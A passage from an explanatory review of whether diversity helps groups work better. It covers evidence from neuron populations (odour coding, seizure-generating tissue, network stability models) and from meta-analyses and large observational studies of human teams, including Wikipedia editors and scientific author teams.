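One bit is enough to tell two equally likely possibilities apart. The mixed group of ten could distinguish about six possibilities, and the uniform group between two and three. Mixed groups had a similar advantage when the current rose and fell eight times a second, as it might when a mouse sniffs. Mixed groups of eight then carried 24.5 bits per sniff, and uniform groups of eight carried 12.6.

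The uniform groups also gained from having more members, because a cell's response varies a little by chance each time. Ten copies carried about twice as much information as two. The recordings therefore support the claim that a group needs differences to get the best result, but not the claim that it needs them to gain at all.

Padmanabhan and Urban's mixed groups combined cells that had never worked together, and neighbouring cells that do may be more alike. Angelo and colleagues (2012) recorded from pairs of mitral cells and measured the "sag", the partial recovery of a neuron's voltage after a current has pushed it down. Sags were more similar within a glomerulus than between glomeruli. A group of 25 cells that work together in the brain may therefore gain less from diversity than the assembled groups did.

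Angelo and colleagues also studied mice engineered so that their sensory neurons all carried the same odour receptor. In these mice, sag differed less between glomeruli, which suggests that the differences are at least partly acquired through the input the cells receive.

Tripathy and colleagues (2013), in *Intermediate intrinsic diversity enhances neural population coding*, tested whether more diversity is always better. They fitted a statistical model to each recorded mitral cell, then calculated how accurately a decoder could reconstruct a stimulus from the activity of different groups of these model cells. Groups with a natural amount of diversity encoded the stimulus more efficiently and robustly than uniform ones, but the best groups combined some diversity with some similarity rather than being as diverse as possible. A likely reason is that several similar neurons can average out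 their noise, whereas if every neuron responds to a different feature, only one noisy neuron encodes each feature.

### Other parts of the brain

Studies of other regions also find that diversity improves coding. *Functional diversity in the retina improves the population code* compares recorded populations of retinal cells, which send visual signals to the brain, with a calculated uniform population that has the same number of cells and spikes. The real population could confuse stimuli several orders of magnitude less often, and its advantage grew with population size. Arribas and colleagues found that the differences they recorded among granule cells in the hippocampus improve the population's encoding.

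*Cortically-Controlled Population Stochastic Facilitation as a Plausible Substrate for Guiding Sensory Transfer* describes networks built partly from living cells of the thalamus, which relays sensory signals. Differences among the cells increased the information that passed through these networks, as they did in a purely simulated version.

Noise can also provide this benefit. Hunsberger, Scott and Eliasmith (2014), in *The Competing Benefits of Noise and Heterogeneity in Neural Coding*, found that adding either noise or differences among neurons helps a population represent a signal better, and that the two benefits are not independent. If noise provides part of what diversity provides, comparing a diverse population with a uniform, low-noise one will make diversity seem more necessary than it is.

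### Neurons from tissue that generates seizures

During a seizure, many neurons fire strongly and together. If unlike neurons are less likely to fire together, a loss of diversity might make seizures easier to start. Rich and colleagues looked for such a loss in tissue surgically removed from patients. They measured how much the distance to threshold varied among neurons, using the standard deviation divided by the mean.

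| Source of the neurons | Number of neurons | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal lobe, seizure-generating area | 13 | 20.3% |
| Frontal lobe of tumour patients without seizures | 12 | 40.8% |
| Temporal lobe of epilepsy patients, outside the seizure-generating area | 77 | 37.1% |

The neurons from the seizure-generating area were only about half as varied as the others, but the evidence is fairly weak. The probabilities of seeing such differences by chance were 0.03 and 0.04, and Rich and colleagues had measured many properties and concentrated on those that differed significantly. The neurons from tumour patients also had a smaller average distance to threshold, which makes their relative spread larger. In the main comparison, with the temporal lobe, the averages were almost equal, but the neurons came from different brain regions in different patients.

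The comparison also does not show whether the loss of diversity came before the seizures. Rich and colleagues suggest that seizures might make neurons more alike by repeatedly giving them all the same input.

The neurons from seizure-generating tissue also needed more current to fire repeatedly and fired more slowly, although one might expect epileptic neurons to be more excitable. The smaller spread could explain this apparent contradiction. Suppose two populations have the same average distance to threshold, 21.5 millivolts, but standard deviations of 7.8 and 4.4 millivolts, as in the recordings. The table shows how many neurons reach threshold when an input raises every neuron's voltage by the same amount.

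| Rise in voltage | Share at threshold, varied population | Share at threshold, more uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| 13 millivolts | 14% | 3% |
| 21.5 millivolts | 50% | 50% |
| 30 millivolts | 86% | 97% |

The more uniform population responds less to a weak input, but its response rises much more steeply as the input grows. Rich and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to the measured firing rates, and the best fits had standard deviations of 7.8 and 5.0 millivolts, close to the spreads they had measured directly.

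### From lost diversity to sudden synchrony

To test whether the smaller spread could lead to seizures, Rich and colleagues simulated a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, set near a point where synchrony might arise, and slowly increased the input to the excitatory ones. Firing and synchrony rose gradually with the excitatory spread from healthy tissue, but could rise abruptly with the spread from seizure-generating tissue. The next table shows how abruptly the excitatory neurons' firing increased.

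| Excitatory spread | Inhibitory spread | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 mV (healthy) | 16.75 mV | 0.015 |
| 7.8 mV (healthy) | 2.5 mV | 0.042 |
| 4.4 mV (seizure-generating) | 16.75 mV | 0.033 |
| 4.4 mV (seizure-generating) | 2.5 mV | 0.105 |

Only the last network had more than one steady level of activity for the same input. As the input grew, the lower level disappeared and the network jumped to strong, rhythmic firing.

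The most abrupt change therefore required the inhibitory neurons to be very similar to one another too. Rich and colleagues could not measure how much human inhibitory neurons differ, because patch clamping reaches too few of them. They expect these neurons to differ more than excitatory ones, and suggest that this could protect the brain even when excitatory neurons have become too alike. The recordings therefore support the part of the explanation about excitatory neurons, but the part about inhibitory neurons remains an assumption.

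Other work on human tissue points to different causes of seizures. Buchin, de Frates and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-modal characterization and simulation of human epileptic circuitry*, traced changes in neurons to three kinds of ion channel. In their network model, the changes that occur as epilepsy progresses made the circuit more excitable, and reversing them made it less so. Márquez, Martínez-Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Layer V Neocortical neurons from individuals With drug-resistant epilepsy*, found several changes in the connections between neurons, but the cell bodies were not more excitable. The cell-body result agrees with Rich and colleagues, but the altered connections might explain the seizures without any loss of diversity. Lost diversity could also act alongside these changes.

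Seizures may be less uniform than the simulated jump suggests. *Heterogeneity of ictal firing during generalized seizures in the awake cortex* cites patient recordings in which some neurons fired more and others less as a seizure began and spread. A loss of diversity may still help to start seizures, but a model in which all neurons synchronise leaves out part of what happens.

### Diversity as a damper

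Hutt, Rich and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic neural diversity quenches the dynamic volatility of neural networks*, examined the mechanism more generally. They simulated 100 neurons, with about four fifths of the connections excitatory, and gave all the neurons the same slowly changing input. The network repeatedly switched between a calm state and strong, correlated firing when the neurons were identical, but stayed calm under the same input when their thresholds differed.

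The explanation uses a number Γ, the spectral radius, which measures how close a network is to instability. A disturbance dies out if Γ is below 1 in this model and grows if it is above 1. For identical neurons,

Γ = k × e^(−β²(S + B)²)

where S is the drive, B is the neurons' baseline activity and β sets how steeply they respond. The factor k increases with the number of neurons, the number of connections and the variation in their strength. For neurons with different thresholds,

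Γ = k × γ^(−1/4) × e^(−β²(S + B)²/γ)

where γ is 1 for identical neurons and grows with the variance of the thresholds. With β = 50, B = −0.05 and a threshold variance of 0.05, the values of Γ are roughly:

| Drive | Identical neurons | Unlike neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 × k | 0.2 × k |
| 0.05 | k | 0.2 × k |
| 0.10 | 0.002 × k | 0.2 × k |

Identical neurons all reach the steepest part of their response at the same drive, where the network can become unstable. At other drives they hardly respond to one another. If their thresholds differ, some neurons, but never all, are on the steep part at any drive, so Γ stays almost constant. Diversity therefore makes activity livelier when the drive is weak and steadier when it is strong. In *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, Papo and Buldú (2025) call this a double role.

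The same mechanism may help a brain to learn. Learning can strengthen connections or add new ones, which raises k. In the simulations, this made uniform networks unstable, while networks with very different thresholds remained stable. Diversity raises the limit on k but doesn't remove it, so in the example above a network of unlike neurons would also become unstable if k rose much above 5. More varied thresholds usually make a network more stable, but more varied connection strengths increase k and make it less stable.

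In a University of Ottawa statement, *Cell-to-cell diversity is key to protecting brain from neurological diseases*, Jérémie Lefebvre, one of the researchers, says that "brain cells must be different from each other" for the brain to keep functioning. The model does not show this, because by the same formula a uniform network with few or weak connections is stable at every level of drive. Hutt and colleagues also left out random fluctuations, which might provide some of the same stability.

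### Damping and critical states

Diversity can damp sudden transitions and also keep a network near a critical state, on the border between two regimes. In Hutt and colleagues' formula, diversity keeps Γ nearly constant as the drive changes. If the connections are strong enough to put Γ near 1, the network stays close to the border over a wide range of drives. With weaker connections, it stays well away from the border over the same range. Something other than diversity has to set the strength of the connections.

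Rich and colleagues' more uniform network jumps between two states. Diversity makes this transition gradual, much as adding enough easily excited units did in *Diversity improves performance in excitable networks*.

All of this comes from models, and testing it in whole brains is difficult. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) agrees that diversity can place networks near transitions, but notes that some of the variation among cells averages out in brain scans and scalp recordings. It recommends including diversity in a model only where that diversity changes the predicted behaviour and can be constrained by data.

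### Useful or merely tolerated

Even if diversity is useful, brains may not have evolved it for that purpose. Mishra and Narayanan (2019), in *Disparate forms of heterogeneities and interactions among them drive channel decorrelation*, built models of neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Models with very different internal settings all behaved like real cells. Large differences in ion channels may therefore persist through evolution as long as each neuron works. In a simulated network, these differences still made the cells' responses to identical input less alike.

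Some neurons may also contribute little to a given task. *Neural population coding* describes recordings from primate auditory cortex in which a small group of neurons carried as much information about natural sounds as the whole recorded population. The other neurons may matter for other sounds or tasks, but their differences from the small group added no information about these sounds.

A decisive experiment would make the neurons in a living circuit more alike without changing their average properties, then test how well the circuit works. Genetic changes come closest to doing this. *Heterogeneity of voltage gated sodium current density between neurons decorrelates spiking* reports on mice that lack *Scn1b*, a gene that affects the sodium channels neurons use to fire. It proposes that differences in sodium current help explain why neighbouring neurons mostly fire at different times even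 though their voltages rise and fall together. In its simulations, these differences also kept neurons from synchronising when the connections between them became stronger. But removing a gene can change how each neuron fires as well as how much neurons differ, so either change could explain any harm to the mice.

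## Records and meta-analyses of working teams

Firms and laboratories keep records of who worked on each team and how well it did. These records cover real work and far more groups than any experiment, but nobody assigned the members at random. Success may attract a more varied staff, and managers may give mixed teams the harder projects. Suppose mixed and uniform teams are equally good, and both succeed at 80 per cent of easy projects and 40 per cent of hard ones. If 70 per cent of the mixed teams' projects are hard but only 30 per cent of the uniform teams' are, the mixed teams succeed 52 per cent of the time and the uniform teams 68 per cent, so diversity looks harmful although it has no effect.

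A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. Studies of teams usually report a correlation between diversity and performance, and larger studies get more weight in the average. If a study of 400 teams finds a correlation of 0.02 and a study of 100 teams finds 0.12, the average, weighted by number of teams, is 0.04. Averaging reduces the chance errors of single studies but does not remove any bias they share.

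### The average correlation

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. Because this was a registered report, a journal accepted their plan before they began systematic data collection, which left them less room to choose methods that suited the results. They excluded most student teams, and nearly half of the studies were of management teams.

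They distinguished three kinds of diversity: demographic (age, gender, ethnicity and nationality), cognitive (education, values, personality and intelligence) and job-related (people's function and how long they have been in the organisation or team). The last two columns of the table give the correlations in plainer terms.

| Kind of diversity | Average correlation with performance | Share of the variation in performance | Chance that a team of above-average diversity performs above average |
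|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 | 0.02% | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | 0.04% | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 0.042 | 0.18% | 51.3% |
| All | 0.024 | 0.06% | 50.8% |

The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so job-related diversity accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in performance between teams. The final column assumes that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would give 50 per cent in that column.

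All these averages differ from zero by more than chance would explain, but they are clearly below 0.1, the smallest correlation that Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as substantial. The underlying correlations vary widely, and they estimate that 80 per cent lie between −0.17 and 0.22. At the ends of that range, the 50.8 per cent in the last row would become 45 and 57 per cent.

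These figures measure only straight-line relationships. If performance rises and then falls as diversity increases, as in the study of thinking styles, the correlation can be zero even though diversity matters. Of the 534 English-language reports, 33 tested for a curved relationship, and only one properly checked whether the curve turned downwards instead of levelling off.

Since no working team consists of copies, the averages also can't show whether teams need differences.

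### Harder tasks and missing studies

Job-related and cognitive diversity correlated more strongly with performance when the task was complex, but demographic diversity did not. Wallrich and colleagues judged complexity by the education or professional expertise a task requires, which put professional sports teams in the highest group. Even in that group, the average correlations stayed below 0.1. When the researchers controlled for other features of the studies, only a weak trend for cognitive diversity remained.

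Research and development teams had an average correlation of 0.058, compared with 0.020 for other teams. Studies that measured creativity or innovation had a similar average of 0.056, compared with 0.020 for other studies. The correlation was only 0.011 in studies that measured success by a firm's financial results.

An average can be misleading if journals reject unwelcome results. One common check is whether small studies tend to report stronger correlations than large ones, as they would if small studies were published only when their results were striking. Wallrich and colleagues found no such pattern for demographic or job-related diversity. For cognitive diversity, larger studies reported more positive correlations, the opposite of what this bias would produce.

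A second check did suggest that some negative results were missing. Published studies contained only about 32 per cent of the significant negative correlations for demographic diversity that a statistical model predicted, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 73 per cent. The true average for demographic diversity may therefore be even lower than 0.014. Studies that set out to test a link between diversity and performance also reported stronger correlations than studies that included diversity only as a background variable, so people who read only the headline findings will get too favourable an impression.

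Wallrich and colleagues list eleven earlier meta-analyses. The table compares their result with those of Horwitz and Horwitz (2007), Joshi and Roh (2009), Hülsheger and colleagues (2009), and van Dijk and colleagues (2012). The categories differ slightly between the meta-analyses.

| Meta-analysis | Size | Demographic diversity | Job-related diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and Horwitz | 35 studies | Not significant | 0.10 |
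| Joshi and Roh | 39 studies | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Hülsheger and colleagues | 23 correlations | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| van Dijk and colleagues | 146 studies | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.05 |
| Wallrich and colleagues | 615 reports | 0.014 | 0.042 |

The small positive correlation for job-related diversity has held up well, while the correlation for demographic diversity has moved from slightly below zero to slightly above it. Wallrich and colleagues found no improvement over the years within their data, so mixed teams learning to work together better doesn't seem to explain the shift.

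A later exploratory analysis, *Quantitative metrics for trait and identity distributions* (2025), scored teams on both their diversity and how much identity their members shared. It found no evidence that teams with higher scores won more often or had better financial results.

### Politically mixed Wikipedia editors

Some large observational studies of one kind of team have been more favourable to diversity. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, studied the editors of about 233,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). A team's polarisation is the variance of its members' scores, which is 0 if all the scores are equal and 1 if half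 the members are at each extreme. A computer program rated the articles on Wikipedia's six-step quality scale.

More polarised teams had better articles. In the 2017 preprint by Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, a one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19 for political articles, 2.1 for social issues and 1.8 for science. No two real teams were a full unit apart, however. The average polarisation was 0.074, with a standard deviation of 0.048, and a difference of one standard deviation raised the odds by about 15 per cent for political articles and by 3 to 4 per cent for the others. The plain correlation between polarisation and quality was 0.15, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in quality.

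The comparison controlled for an article's length, number of edits and number of editors, the editors' experience and the team's overall political leaning, but it could not remove the effect of people choosing what to edit. Important topics attract editors from both sides and probably better sources too. The polarisation measure also partly reflects how much editors have written about politics. Editors who have written little about it get a score near 0, so a team can be highly polarised only if it includes people who have written a lot about it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having committed writers. The researchers could estimate the politics of only 1.5 per cent of editors of articles on social issues and 4.3 per cent of editors of articles on science, so the results for political articles deserve the most weight.

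The articles' discussion pages suggest how mixed teams might do better. Polarised teams argued more but about fewer topics, used a wider range of words, made fewer toxic comments and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. Wikipedia also has only one article on each subject, so editors who disagree can't each write their own.

### Research teams of men and women

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, analysed 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000 and inferred the authors' gender from their names. They called a paper novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals, and highly cited if it was in the top 5 per cent for its year.

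Among teams with more than six authors, 48 per cent of papers by mixed teams were novel, compared with a base rate of 44 per cent, and 10.2 per cent were highly cited, compared with 8.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues express these gaps as relative gains of 9.1 and 14.6 per cent. To compare them with the averages from the meta-analysis, we can convert them into correlations. If a share m of the teams are mixed and a share p of all papers succeed, then

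correlation = gap × √(m(1 − m)) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

The correlation is largest when half of the teams are mixed, and even then it is only about 0.04 for novelty and 0.02 for citations. The effect is therefore similar in size to the one in the meta-analysis, and 6.6 million papers are enough to detect it.

The researchers controlled for team size, journal quality, the institution's prestige and the authors' earlier success. They also compared papers by the same scientist, so lasting differences in ability between scientists can't explain the result. Mixed teams had a wider range of expertise and larger networks of past collaborators, and controlling for both reduced the gap but did not remove it.

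Large same-gender teams may be unusual in ways that these controls miss. Women were about 42 per cent of the authors, so eight authors chosen at random would all be of one gender only about one time in 75. Scientists may also choose different colleagues for their more ambitious projects. Yang and colleagues call their study non-causal.

Other studies of scientists have found different results. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 25,000 management papers that found no significant effect of gender diversity. The 2025 study itself covers over 130,000 papers from the PLOS journals, most of them biomedical, and uses author contribution statements to separate leaders from supporting members. Citations rose and then fell as either group became more mixed. Mixed leadership was associated with fewer citations in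 small teams and made no significant difference in large ones, while mixed support was associated with more citations in teams of every size.

In the most cited teams, all the leaders were women and all the supporting members were men. Such a team is mixed overall but uniform within each role, so a single diversity score for the team would not show this pattern.

### Why the gains are so much smaller than in models

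The contrast arises partly because copies of one agent in Hong and Page's search model gain nothing from working together, while ten engineers of the same age and gender still know different things. Models also usually leave out the difficulties of working together.

Those losses can arise even when nobody quarrels. If an engineer and a lawyer spend three hours of a 40-hour week explaining their terms to each other, they lose 7.5 per cent of their working time. Conflict may do more harm. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026) combined 268 samples of teams and found that every kind of conflict was associated with worse performance.

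| What members disagree about | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| The content and goals of the work | −0.09 |
| Personal incompatibilities | −0.28 |
| How to carry out the work | −0.33 |
| Status within the team | −0.38 |

Diverse teams also seem to have more conflict. Wallrich and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues in which differences in personality, values and culture correlated with conflict at 0.14. In *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 effects from 38,304 teams and found that demographically more diverse teams had more social categorisation, in which people sort colleagues into "us" and "them".

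As a rough calculation, if diversity raises personal conflict with a strength of 0.14 and such conflict lowers performance with a strength of 0.28, the loss is 0.14 × 0.28, or about 0.04. This would reduce a benefit of 0.06 to 0.02, close to the average that Wallrich and colleagues found. The calculation assumes that conflict causes poor performance, but poor performance may instead cause conflict. If conflict were the main reason for the small average, we would also expect diversity to help less in teams whose members depend closely on one another, but Wallrich and colleagues found no significant difference for such teams.

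The studies may also measure the wrong differences. Suppose differences in knowledge correlate at 0.3 with performance, but demographic differences correlate at only 0.1 with differences in knowledge. If demographic differences affect performance only through knowledge, their correlation with performance will be 0.03.

The formulas that turn a team's membership into a diversity score can add to the measurement problem. Many studies of age use the standard deviation, which is 20 years for a team aged 25, 25, 65 and 65, but only 15 for a team aged 25, 38, 52 and 65. The first team gets the higher score, although the second covers more generations. Poor measurement is consistent with the weak results for age and ethnicity, and with the stronger effect of political differences on political articles. But it can't easily explain the whole gap, because job-related diversity should reflect differences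 in knowledge much better, and its average correlation is still only 0.042.

Finally, many teams may do work that doesn't benefit from differences among their members. In Amir and colleagues' model of agents, diversity brings no gain when an even spread of effort does just as well. The same may be true of a team that packs boxes. In a small meta-analysis, Bowers and colleagues (2000) found that uniform teams did better on simple tasks and mixed teams did better on difficult ones. The stronger correlations for research and innovation fit this pattern.

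This explanation would predict large gains on the right tasks, but the average for research and development teams is only 0.058. The studies may classify tasks too crudely to reveal larger gains, since the amount of education a job requires is a poor guide to whether the job can be divided. Wallrich and colleagues could not test this well because many reports didn't make clear what the teams did.
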